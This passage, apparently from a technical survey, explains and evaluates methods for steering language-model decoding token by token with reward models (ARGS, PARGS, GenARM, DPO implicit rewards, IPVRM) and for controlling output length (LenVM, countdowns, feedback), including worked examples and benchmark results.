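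That drawback becomes serious when the model rarely reaches the best ending. Suppose that, in Rashid and colleagues' example, the reward of 6 depends on one later token that has a one-in-a-million probability, and the reward is −6 otherwise. The best ending is still 6, so with β = 1 and equal base probabilities, a best-ending scorer would choose this prefix 88 percent of the time. The scorer would then greatly raise the rare token's probability, but the program would still miss that token in about 86 percent of cases and end with −6. If the program only considered the most probable tokens, it would always miss the rare one. The exact rule would almost always choose the prefix with the certain reward of 4.

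For sampling, the right target is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations. Learning to predict the value of the best ending is difficult even when only one top-scoring response is needed, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. If ten candidates all have a true value of 0.5 and each is estimated from eight rollouts, the highest estimate averages about 0.76.

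In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, FaRMA outperformed Controlled Decoding. On 100 summaries, its average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.15 for Controlled Decoding and 0.98 for the base model. FaRMA took 5 minutes instead of 29, because one run of its scorer rates every possible next token. But the two scorers also differ in training data and design. A third scorer, which learned from preference pairs without the best-ending target, reached 1.56, so the target may account for only part of FaRMA's lead.

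## Can token scores be learned from judgments of whole responses?

A model can learn useful token scores from judgments of whole responses, but the judgments alone often don't determine how much credit each token should get. Each method therefore adds an assumption, for example that the preferred response also has the better opening. How well the scores work depends partly on that assumption. It also depends on how the scores are used, because guided decoding acts on each score immediately, while training averages over many of them.

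### Scoring prefixes with an outcome reward model

Many developers already have an outcome reward model, which scores finished responses only. To train one, they show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. If r is the model's score, the usual loss for a pair is

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 2, for example, corresponds to an 88 percent chance that a person prefers the response with the higher score.

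The shortcut is to apply this model to prefixes without training it any further. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add each of the base model's most probable next tokens to the prefix and score the result. A candidate's total is

ln p(t | s) + w × r(s + t)

where w sets the strength of the guidance. The program then picks the token with the highest total or samples according to the totals.

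The test used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between replies from an assistant meant to be helpful and harmless. With w = 1.5 and ten candidates per step, the average reward was 19.56 percent higher than when the program always chose the base model's most probable token. GPT-4 rated the guided reply at least as good as the unguided one 64 percent of the time.

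The average reward came from the same reward model that guided the text, so GPT-4's ratings are better evidence of quality. But even this average rose with w only up to a point and then fell, so choosing tokens with higher prefix scores eventually led to finished responses with lower scores from the same model. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward.

### What training on full responses leaves open

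The loss above depends only on the scores of finished responses. Changing the model's score for the prefix "Aye, the lamp wants" from 3 to −50 would leave the loss the same, as long as the scores of all finished responses didn't change. A reward model that minimises the loss on full responses may therefore give a prefix any score, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) state as a theorem in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*.

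Their extreme case is a model that scores finished responses perfectly and gives every unfinished one a zero. ARGS would then add the same number to every candidate token's score, and renormalising would remove it. The output would follow the base model exactly until the last token, when guidance could change almost nothing about the response.

The measurements in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) look much more encouraging. Llama-3.1-8B answered 50 prompts from HH-RLHF in blocks of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens, and a small reward model scored the text after each block. The correlation between these scores and the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there are no ties, 71 percent of response pairs were already in their final order after one block, and 92 percent after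 three. Quamar and colleagues class the scorer as a process reward model but describe it as a general-purpose model trained on human preference data.

Both results can be true because the theorem concerns what the loss guarantees, while the correlations describe how one trained network behaves. A network uses the same weights for every text, so what it learns about rude or helpful wording in finished responses also affects its scores for prefixes. Some training responses are short, and the opening of a long response can closely resemble a short one. The loss doesn't force a network to give every prefix a score of zero, and a real network is unlikely to do so.

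The correlations are also weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. After three blocks, the prefix contains three quarters of the longest possible response, so the prefix score and the final score mostly measure the same text. Suppose the final score were the sum of four independent, equally variable contributions, one per block. The first block's contribution would then have a correlation of 0.5 with the total, even though it couldn't be used to predict the other three. Prefix scores would still rank openings correctly in that case. They fail when an opening raises the current score but makes a bad ending more likely, and an average over 50 prompts can hide such cases. If the correlation was calculated across prompts, it may also be partly due to some prompts getting higher scores than others, which doesn't help in choosing between two tokens for the same prompt.

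Direct comparisons of prefixes give lower figures. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, cut pairs of responses from HH-RLHF to the same length and checked whether outcome reward models still scored the preferred one higher. The models did so 57 percent of the time after 5 tokens and 60 percent after 50, against 50 percent for guessing. Even a perfect judge of prefixes would score well below 100 percent on this test, because a better opening sometimes leads to a worse response. Even on finished responses, the reward model in *ARGS* matched human preferences only 75 percent of the time.

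Rashid and colleagues also compared a reward model with two people who judged which of two partial or full summaries looked more promising. Its scores matched their judgments on 80 percent of full summaries but only 43 to 50 percent of partial ones. However, each figure is based on only about ten pairs, since the 40 pairs were divided among four lengths.

### Letting a prefix inherit the label

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose, PARGS, is to train the reward model on prefixes as well. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length i and use the loss

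−ln σ(r(first i tokens of preferred) − r(first i tokens of rejected))

for randomly chosen lengths. Each prefix inherits the label of its full response. This doesn't require every opening of a preferred response to be the better one. As with the rollout labels in the previous section, the same opening can appear with both labels, and training averages over them. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ(r(a) − r(b)) becomes the probability that a response starting with a beats a response starting with b.

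That probability can differ greatly from the prefix value. Suppose people always prefer a compliant response to a non-compliant one and choose at random otherwise. If 10 percent of responses starting with one token comply and 1 percent of those starting with another do, most comparisons are between two non-compliant responses. The response starting with the better token is preferred 54.5 percent of the time. With a guidance strength of 1, the learned scores therefore raise that token's odds by a factor of only 1.2, while the exact signal would raise them by a factor of 10. The continuations also come from the preference dataset instead of the base model, so the scores reflect how other writers tend to finish the text.

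Rashid and colleagues prove that their rule's next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different optimal models, one for texts of length i and one for texts of length i − 1. They do not claim that the rule is exact, but they accept it because the exact rule requires summing over all continuations.

They tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts with GPT2-large and on dialogue with Llama-2-7B. The table gives average rewards over 100 samples, measured with a separate reward model trained on full responses.

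| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.11 | −1.42 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 |
| Best of 10 responses | 2.20 | 0.17 |
| DPO (retrained model) | 0.81 | −0.79 |

ARGS always chose the token with the highest total, while PARGS sampled. When PARGS also chose the highest total, it scored 2.06 on summaries and −0.97 on dialogue. Prefix training therefore helped with summaries, but in dialogue the difference between PARGS and ARGS was not statistically significant. ARGS also did much better than the base model on summaries, so its prefix scores can't have been arbitrary in practice. It also beat Controlled Decoding, whose scorer learns from rollouts and has a better theoretical basis.

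In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often a preference label still holds after a response is truncated. They shortened the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, had a model complete it, and used a reward model to compare the result with the other response, which was left whole. The original ranking held in 91.4 to 98.5 percent of cases, depending on the models and data. This is a mild test, because only one response is cut and it loses only its end. Another of their experiments is more relevant to short prefixes. They cut both responses at various points and sampled completions. The preferred response's prefix led to better completions on average from very early on, and the gap grew with prefix length, but more and more slowly.

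### Score consistency and preference consistency

Xie and colleagues impose a stricter requirement, which they call score consistency. If one finished response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must also score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that, under this requirement, always picking the highest-scoring next token produces the best response.

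However, the requirement can remove the guidance if taken literally. Suppose responses starting with A are rated 1 or 4, and responses starting with B are rated 2 or 3. Since 4 is more than 3, A must score at least as high as B. Since 2 is more than 1, B must score at least as high as A. The two tokens therefore get the same score, so the scores don't favor A, even though it leads to the best response. The proof assumes that such ties don't occur, but most openings of real responses can lead to both good and bad endings.

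In practice, their method, SP-PRM, treats score consistency as a tendency and trains on truncated pairs with the same type of loss as PARGS. It adds preference consistency, meaning that scores should also match how people would judge the partial text itself. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 as judges in place of people. These judges favoured the prefix of the preferred full response less than 45 percent of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65 percent at 50 tokens. Large outcome reward models agreed with the judges more than 65 percent of the time at every length.

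SP-PRM therefore uses a large outcome reward model as a filter. If it gives the rejected response's prefix the higher score, the pair gets a weight of zero. Otherwise the loss is

−(1/H) × ln σ(r(preferred prefix) − r(rejected prefix))

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the large model's verdict. The weight 1/H is about 1.4 when the large model scores the two prefixes almost equally, and about 5.2 when the scores differ by 3. Short prefixes tend to get small weights, because the scores differ less.

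The filter removes pairs in which the worse-looking opening led to the better response, but these are the pairs that could train a scorer to look ahead. One example would be a pair in which the worse response opens with a polite refusal and later supplies the dangerous procedure. The filter also depends on an outcome reward model's scores for prefixes, which are the kind of score that the method is meant to replace.

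With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, replacing the outcome reward model with SP-PRM raised the share of replies that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the base model's. The share rose from 56.3 to 57.0 percent for ARGS, which scores one token at a time, and from 68.0 to 74.3 percent for a search over longer chunks of text. But it also rose from 71.7 to 77.7 percent for choosing the best of 64 finished responses, a method that never scores a prefix. Much of the gain may therefore come from SP-PRM scoring responses better in general.

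### A reward made of token probabilities

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the decomposition into the reward model. Their token-level reward model is itself a language model, with next-token probabilities π_r, and the reward for a response is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

r(response) = Σ ln π_r(token | prefix)

They train it on ordinary preference pairs, without truncation. The loss is

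−ln σ(β_r × r(preferred) − β_r × r(rejected))

where β_r is a fixed setting. To write, the program multiplies the base probability of each token by π_r(t | s)^(1/β) and renormalises. One run of the reward model scores the whole vocabulary, while ARGS has to score candidates separately.

A model trained on harmlessness preferences gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in a reply about handling disagreement, and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in a harmful version. On 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's replies 65 percent of the time and ARGS's 26 percent. Against a model retrained with DPO, GenARM won 48 percent of comparisons and lost 45 percent. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 7.7 seconds for ARGS and 131 seconds for a method that drafts a continuation for every candidate.

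A 7-billion-parameter GenARM reward model can also guide a 70-billion-parameter base model. It gave the larger model more than 70 percent of the improvement that retraining with DPO would have given. In the same tests, text guided by ARGS often turned to gibberish as responses got longer.

Xu and colleagues prove that a sum of token log probabilities can represent any reward r, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Dividing exp(r) for each response by the total over all responses gives a probability distribution, and any distribution over responses can be written as a product of next-token probabilities.

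### The token rewards inside DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) retrains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It produces token scores as a by-product. The derivation starts from the best distribution for a graded reward, π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, familiar from the section on exact signals. Here π_ref is the reference model, meaning the model before DPO. Solving for the reward gives

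r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

DPO puts this expression into the usual loss for preference pairs. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, which cancels. The remaining loss depends only on the model π that DPO is training:

−ln σ(β ln(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

Each log ratio splits into a sum over tokens, so the implicit reward of token t after prefix s is

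β ln(π(t | s)/π_ref(t | s))

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, credit this token-level reading to Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper, *From r to Q*.

If DPO reaches the optimum, this reward is β times the exact signal, because the exact rule multiplies a token's base probability by V(s + t)/V(s). In the earlier A/B example with β = 0.2, the implicit reward is −0.28 for A and +0.15 for B. Using these scores to guide the reference model would reproduce the retrained model. They are more useful for guiding a different model or as rewards in further training.

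### Why a sum says little about its parts

If token scores can be any numbers, no amount of data about totals can determine how each total is split among tokens, because different splits can give the same total, as in potential-based shaping.

GenARM and DPO restrict the scores, because a model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1 after every prefix. But this restriction doesn't determine the scores when the data are sparse. Suppose the only comparisons are between two responses of two tokens each, "A c" and "B d", and people prefer "A c" 80 percent of the time. With β_r = 1, a GenARM reward model fits this perfectly if it makes "A c" four times as likely as "B d". Here are three ways to do that.

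| π_r(A) | π_r(c) after A | π_r(d) after B | "A c" | "B d" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

All three rows have the same loss. Guidance would favour A in the first row, leave the first token unaffected in the second, and favour B in the third. The same ambiguity arises for DPO if the reference model gives every token here a probability of 0.5.

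Comparisons with the other two responses would remove it. If people like "B c" as much as "A c", and "A d" as much as "B d", only the second row fits. In general, if the data determine the relative rewards of all possible responses, they also determine the distribution over responses and therefore its next-token probabilities. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the rewards of the others depend on how the network generalises.

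*Se-DPO* (2026) shows that the highest-ranked tokens can change during training. The ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit DPO reward became more similar to the final ranking as training went on, but the top 20 percent still overlapped only partly with the final top 20 percent. Some of this change is expected because the model itself was changing.

GenARM's decoding rule would not be exact even with complete data, because its token scores give every continuation the same weight, however unlikely the base model is to write it. Suppose the base model starts with A or B equally often, and after A it writes c only 1 percent of the time. Let exp(r) be 9 for "A c", 1 for "A d", and 2 for both responses that start with B. A perfectly trained GenARM model gives A a score of 10/14, so with β = 1 the guided program starts with A 71 percent of the time. The exact probability is 35 percent,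 because the base model rarely follows A with c. After A, the guided program still writes d 92 percent of the time, which produces the response with the lowest reward. DPO's ratios avoid this problem when the reference model is also the model being guided, since they already account for its probabilities.

### Training every prefix directly

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, keep DPO's log ratios but change the training objective. They work on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. An earlier method, Implicit PRM, trains the sum of the log ratios over a whole solution to predict whether the answer is correct, then uses partial sums to judge unfinished solutions. Gao and colleagues object that this training never constrained the partial sums.

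Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) computes the average log ratio up to each token,

v(k) = (β/k) × Σ ln(π(token | prefix)/π_ref(token | prefix))

where the sum covers the first k tokens. It then trains this average at every prefix. For a solution of T tokens, the loss is

−(1/T) Σ ln σ(v(k) − m) if the answer is correct

−(1/T) Σ ln σ(−v(k) − m) if it is wrong

The margin m pushes the scores of the two groups further apart. As with rollout-trained predictors, every prefix gets the final outcome as its label. Because of the margin and the selection of balanced training pairs, the scores can rank prefixes but are not calibrated probabilities.

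The clearest gains came on ProcessBench, a test of whether a model can find the wrong step in a solution. With Qwen3-0.6B, the F1 score (out of 100) rose from 25.4 for Implicit PRM to 39.1, and with Llama-3.2-3B from 30.0 to 38.3. With Qwen3-8B, it rose only from 42.2 to 45.6. The solutions in this test have a different format from the training data, which may be why scores trained only on totals did badly. When choosing the best of several finished solutions, the two methods were almost equally accurate with Qwen3-8B, at 46.8 and 46.7 percent.

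Giving more weight to early prefixes in the loss improved detection of wrong steps, while giving more weight to late ones improved the choice among finished solutions. A single scorer may therefore not be best for both tasks.

Even so, IPVRM's scores for single tokens are weak. Gao and colleagues stopped solutions at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens, and sampled one continuation for each. Across 2,500 such branches, the score of the whole prefix gave some indication of success, with a successful branch scoring higher than a failed one 64 percent of the time. But the change in score caused by the new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success.

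A low correlation is unsurprising, because one token rarely decides a long solution and a single continuation is a noisy measure. If tokens typically changed the chance of success by 5 percentage points, even a perfect signal would reach a correlation of only about 0.1. The design of the score may also lower the correlation. Training constrains the average, but a token's score is the change in the sum. At the 500th token, an error of 0.001 in the average changes the sum by 0.5, so a small error in a well-trained prefix score can outweigh a token's real effect.

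### Do the scores help as training rewards?

Token scores can help training even when they are too noisy to choose single tokens well. Gao and colleagues trained four models on mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They kept the reward for a correct final answer throughout and added token rewards from different sources. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of problems.

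| Model | Final answer only | With DPO token rewards | With IPVRM | IPVRM, also scoring unsampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

DPO's token rewards lowered accuracy for two of the four models, while IPVRM raised it for all four. The gain for Llama-3.2-3B without the extra tokens was only 0.1 points. Errors in token rewards do less harm here in training than in decoding. A token's credit can include the rewards of later tokens, so some mistakes in dividing a response's total among its tokens cancel out, and the check of the final answer corrects others.

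The scorer also has to be updated as the model trains, because prefix values change when the model does. When Gao and colleagues simply updated the scorer on new solutions, its accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the model ended up worse than with a fixed scorer. For a given problem, the new solutions were often mostly correct or mostly wrong. Giving more weight to the rarer outcome, or adjusting the scorer's threshold to each problem's difficulty, prevented the collapse.

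DPO's implicit rewards worked better when Zhu and colleagues used them to set how far a second round of DPO could move each token's probability from the reference model. Compared with the best existing method, this raised win rates by up to 7.5 percentage points on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, three tests of instruction following.

A simpler change is to run DPO on truncated pairs. Xiao and colleagues cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, so that the loss gives more weight to early tokens. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-corrected win rate of a Mistral-7B model from 12.9 to 24.7 percent and that of a Llama-3-8B model from 16.9 to 28.4 percent. Results were mixed for a Llama-3-8B model that had already learned to follow instructions. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 65.9 to 70.4 percent, but its uncorrected win rate fell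 from 63.3 to 58.2 percent, its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 36.3 to 29.1 percent, and its responses became about a fifth shorter.

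## How well can length limits be enforced token by token?

A program can enforce a limit on the number of tokens by counting them. It forces the end-of-sequence token at the maximum and blocks that token until the response reaches the minimum. Making a response reach a natural end at the right length is much harder because the program must estimate how much more text the response needs. The Length Value Model (LenVM) learns such an estimate from sampled responses and roughly doubles a benchmark score for hitting an exact length. But it predicts a kind of average, and hitting an exact length requires the probability of ending there.

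### Counting and forced stops

Cutting responses off at a token limit enforces the limit but can leave the text unfinished. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), models received a prompt to critique images in a few dozen words, and the software capped every response at 200 tokens. All the critiques stayed within the cap, but for the three most verbose models, 21, 38 and 92 percent of them stopped mid-sentence.

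Blocking the end-of-sequence token enforces a minimum length, but a model that has finished its answer may pad it. Minimums matter most for very long texts. In the story-writing tests of *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), most models came reasonably close to targets under 10,000 tokens but fell short of longer ones.

People usually specify length in words, and the same 100 words take a different number of tokens in different models. A model may also follow targets in one unit much better than in the other. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked models to summarize government reports, with length targets between 100 and 400 words or tokens. Llama-3.1-8B missed word targets by an average of 33 words and token targets by 109 tokens. Qwen3-8B missed them by 61 words and 52 tokens.

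Even very short exact lengths are hard to get from a prompt alone. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, complied 49.5 percent of the time. When told instead to avoid any other number of words, they complied 28.9 percent of the time. A range was easier to meet, with six of the models staying between 8 and 12 words in 89 percent of their answers.

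### What the signal has to predict

If k tokens remain before the limit, the prefix value for a maximum length is the probability that the base model will finish within k tokens. For a minimum length, it is the probability that the model will generate at least k more tokens, and for an exact length, exactly k more. All three come from the same distribution over remaining lengths. Pachet and Roy's hardness result shows that no efficient method can compute the exact-length probability for every model, so practical methods estimate lengths from samples.

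Those samples vary a lot in length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) drew 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and found heavy-tailed lengths, meaning a few responses were far longer than the typical one. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows six example prompts for which the longest response was two to four times the median length.

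### How LenVM scores a prefix

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, summarise the remaining length in one number. Each token still to come costs 1 − γ, where γ is slightly less than 1, and the cost shrinks by a factor of γ with each step into the future. If l tokens remain, the total is

−(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + … + γ^(l − 1)) = −(1 − γ^l)

This value is 0 at the end of a response and approaches −1 when many tokens remain. With γ = 0.997, the setting for Qwen2.5 models, it is −0.03 with 10 tokens left, −0.26 with 100 and −0.95 with 1,000. The limited range stops a few very long responses from dominating the training loss. In tests, predicting this value gave smaller length errors than predicting the length itself or its logarithm.

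Labelling the training data requires no human judge because each label is computed from a token count. The researchers sampled up to 16 responses per prompt from a fixed model, on mathematics, code and general conversation. For every prefix, they computed the value from the number of tokens that followed, and trained LenVM to predict it by minimising squared error. As with other predictors trained on rollouts, the prediction approaches the average value over the fixed model's continuations.

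During decoding, the program takes up to 15 of the base model's most probable next tokens and runs LenVM on the prefix with each one added. It then chooses a token as follows.

| Limit | Token chosen |
|---|---|
| Exactly N tokens | Value closest to −(1 − γ^k), where k is the number of tokens left in the budget |
| At most N tokens | Value closest to 0 |
| At least N tokens | Lowest value |

The last two rules don't use N. They push the response to be as short as possible whether the limit is 50 tokens or 1,000, even if the response was never likely to reach 1,000. They also ignore the probabilities the base model assigns to the candidates, so they can select an improbable token. For a word limit, a developer could train a similar model that applies the cost and the discount only when a token starts a new word.

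### Shortening text by degrees

LenVM can also make responses shorter without a fixed limit. Let p(t) be the base probability of candidate t, v(t) the LenVM value after it, and λ a positive strength setting. Shorter text has values nearer 0, so the new probabilities q(t) should raise the average value while staying close to the base model:

maximise Σ q(t) × v(t) − (1/λ) × KL divergence of q from p

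This has the same form as the goal for graded rewards, so the best q(t) is proportional to

p(t) × exp(λ v(t))

Suppose two tokens are equally probable. One leads to 50 more tokens and has a value of −0.139, and the other leads to 150 more and has a value of −0.363. With λ = 10, the program chooses the first 90 percent of the time.

The paper uses a coefficient β in place of λ in the formula, and describes negative values of β as shortening the text. Under the paper's own definition of the value, negative values would lengthen the text. With β = −10, the longer option would get the 90 percent. The paper's analysis of individual tokens contains a similar reversal. Both passages make sense if the value is the positive quantity 1 − γ^l, so the program may well store it that way. In the reported experiments, responses did get shorter as β became more negative.

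The strength needed also depends on γ. For Qwen3 models, the researchers used γ = 0.9998, which brings the values of 50 and 150 remaining tokens much closer together. The same 90 percent preference would then require a λ of about 114.

Like Controlled Decoding, this rule averages over continuations before exponentiating, so it isn't the exact signal for a reward on the whole response.

### Results for LenVM

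The main test adapts LIFEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wei Zhang and colleagues. The original sets limits of 16 to 8,192 English words or Chinese characters for question answering, summarising, reasoning and creative writing. The adapted version, LIFEBench-token, uses the same 360 tasks with targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens. When a task asks for an exact length, a response that hits it gets 100 points, one 10 percent too long gets 82, and one 10 percent too short gets 61. When a task sets a maximum or minimum, a response loses points only if it violates that limit.

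Each pair in the table shows the result without LenVM, then with it. The deviation is the average distance from an exact target, as a share of the target.

| Base model | Exactly: score | Exactly: deviation | At most: score | At least: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.6 → 62.6 | 83% → 56% | 92.1 → 93.0 | 94.6 → 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.9 → 64.8 | 71% → 44% | 98.5 → 96.1 | 89.1 → 99.5 |
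| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.8 → 67.2 | 90% → 57% | 87.0 → 99.4 | 99.3 → 99.8 |

The gain for exact lengths is about as large on the newer Qwen3 model as on the older ones, but a deviation of 44 percent is still far from exact. If every response were 22 percent too long, the score would also be about 65, so some of the guided responses must have missed by much more than others. These scores measure only length, not the quality of the text. That matters because considering more candidates improves the score, from 29.3 with one candidate to 72.1 with 128, but also lets in less probable tokens.

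Newer proprietary models did poorly without guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.2 for exact lengths with reasoning turned on, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.8. Part of the difficulty is probably the unit of length, since token boundaries aren't visible to a model the way word boundaries are to a reader.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B with LenVM's gentler reweighting solved about 63 percent, using roughly 200 tokens on average. A hard cut-off with the same average length solved only 6 percent, but it is a weak baseline because it counts every unfinished solution as wrong.

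Asking for a short solution in the prompt works much better. Qwen2.5-7B solved 81.0 percent of the GSM8K problems this way with an average of 198 tokens, compared with 86.3 percent for LenVM with 192. At around 210 tokens, the difference was only one point. On MATH500, a harder set, prompting solved 39.7 percent with 333 tokens, and LenVM solved 47.5 percent with 317. Another simple method raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every step, but a signal that acts only on the decision to stop can't lead the model towards a shorter solution. This method solved 28.6 percent of MATH500 with 307 tokens, while LenVM solved 45.6 percent with 306.

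On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, LenVM shortened Qwen3-30B's solutions from 6,595 to 5,611 tokens, and accuracy fell from 60.0 to 54.2 percent. A version of the model retrained with a length penalty used about as many tokens and solved 51.3 percent.

Running LenVM at every step made generation 4.55 times slower for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the LenVM had only 1.5 billion parameters. Skipping the steps where the base model's next-token prediction was already fairly confident left LenVM running on about a fifth of the steps and reduced the slowdown to 1.9 times.

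### When the average length misleads

Suppose 100 tokens remain in the budget and the base model gives four candidates the same probability. The last three columns show how often the base model's continuations would meet each kind of limit.

| Candidate | Tokens still to come | LenVM value | At most 100 | Exactly 100 | At least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50 or 150, equally often | −0.251 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
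| X | 100 in 20% of cases, otherwise 150 | −0.342 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Y | Always 90 | −0.237 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Z | 50 in 90% of cases, otherwise 500 | −0.203 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

For an exact length, LenVM's target is −0.260, so the program chooses W. W's continuations average 100 tokens, but none is exactly that long. The exact signal would always choose X, the only candidate whose continuations can be exactly 100 tokens long. For a maximum, the program chooses Z, which exceeds the limit one time in ten, although Y never does. For a minimum, it correctly chooses X.

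LenVM's choice is less final than the table suggests, because the program scores new candidates after every token. If the response is heading for 150 tokens, later choices may shorten it. This repeated correction probably explains much of LenVM's success. But the value after W doesn't show whether the response can end well at 100 tokens.

The value isn't a reliable estimate of the average length either. Converted back into tokens, it gives 96 for W and 76 for Z, although their true averages are 100 and 95. Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that this conversion always underestimates the average when the length can vary. The training loss also has to weight every token equally. If it weighted every response equally instead, each token in a short response would count more, and a response that starts like W would appear to need only 72 tokens.

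Predicting the whole distribution of lengths would avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues' method ProD-D samples several responses to a prompt, sorts their lengths into bins, and trains a small network to predict the share in each bin. Its average error in predicting the median length for Qwen2.5-7B was 56.8 tokens, compared with 60.7 for a version trained only on the median. ProD-D predicts from the prompt, but a similar network used to guide decoding would have to make a prediction for every candidate prefix. For exact lengths, it would also need bins one token wide near the target.

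### Countdowns, feedback and revision

Another approach puts the count into the text, so that the base model's next-token probabilities can depend on it. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, tell the model to write a number before each word, counting down to zero. Software then removes the numbers. When GPT-4.1 wrote texts of 1 to 1,000 words on any topic, the countdown raised the share of texts with exactly the right length from 1.9 to 94.2 percent.

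The countdown did less well on real requests. On 175 instructions with target lengths, it raised GPT-4.1's share of exact matches from 9.7 to 74.9 percent, according to the paper's detailed results, although the abstract gives a figure above 95. The quality score fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model wrote a free draft before the countdown version, quality rose to 5.33, with 66.9 percent exact matches. On the original LIFEBench, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's score for exact lengths from 62.9 to 85.9.

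Xiao, Wang and colleagues found that models estimate the length of their own texts less accurately as the texts get longer. Their method, Dynamic Feedback, therefore uses a program to count. It pauses the model at the end of each sentence and inserts the current count before the model continues. In Qwen3-8B's summaries, the average error fell from 61 to 21 words and from 3.8 to 0.6 sentences, with little change in quality. Qwen3-4B's error in tokens rose slightly, from 58 to 61. On general questions, the feedback sometimes led the model to reach the target by giving a worse answer, but further training corrected this.

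LCG, a 2025 method by Gu and colleagues, revises finished responses. In the version that Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested, each round gives the model its previous response and the number of tokens to add or remove. An acceptance rule then weighs the new length against the quality of the text. LenVM can guide the writing within each round. The table compares how well these methods meet exact length targets on LIFEBench-token, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model.

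| Method | Model calls | Score | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1 | 30.9 | 71% |
| Countdown | 1 | 28.8 | 141% |
| LenVM | 1 | 64.8 | 44% |
| Closest of 8 responses | 8 | 58.1 | 29% |
| Dynamic Feedback | 8 | 66.6 | 16% |
| LCG | 8 | 71.3 | 14% |
| LCG with LenVM | 2 | 73.8 | 11% |
| LCG with LenVM | 8 | 83.6 | 6% |

The number of calls only roughly indicates how much computation a method needs. Dynamic Feedback and LCG both make eight calls, but each Dynamic Feedback call writes one part of a single response, while each LCG call writes or revises a whole one. Two rounds of LCG with LenVM beat eight rounds without it. Those two guided rounds would take about as long as four unguided rounds if LenVM skips the easy steps, and about as long as nine if it doesn't. The countdown's poor result is weak evidence about word limits, because the researchers had to adapt it to tokens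 and the base model is small.

### Training and internal representations of length

Developers who can change the model's weights don't need a separate scorer. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 minus the relative error in length, or 0 if the error exceeds 100 percent. A 120-word response to a request for 100 words gets 0.8. The method also trains the model to count the words in its own responses, so even a response of the wrong length provides a correct counting example. Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scores on three length benchmarks rose by about 21 points on average and were 4.59 points higher than with the strongest competing reinforcement learning method. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by 1.45 points.

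A small model can match a requested length almost exactly if it receives a length signal at every token. In *Progress Ratio Embeddings*, Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues (2025) trained a 400-million-parameter summariser with an extra input showing what fraction of the requested length it had written. Its news summaries missed the requested length by an average of 0.5 tokens, compared with 1.6 for a model that received a countdown of the tokens left. The countdown model also became much less accurate above 350 tokens because its training had included few summaries that long, whereas the fraction runs from 0 to 1 for any target length.

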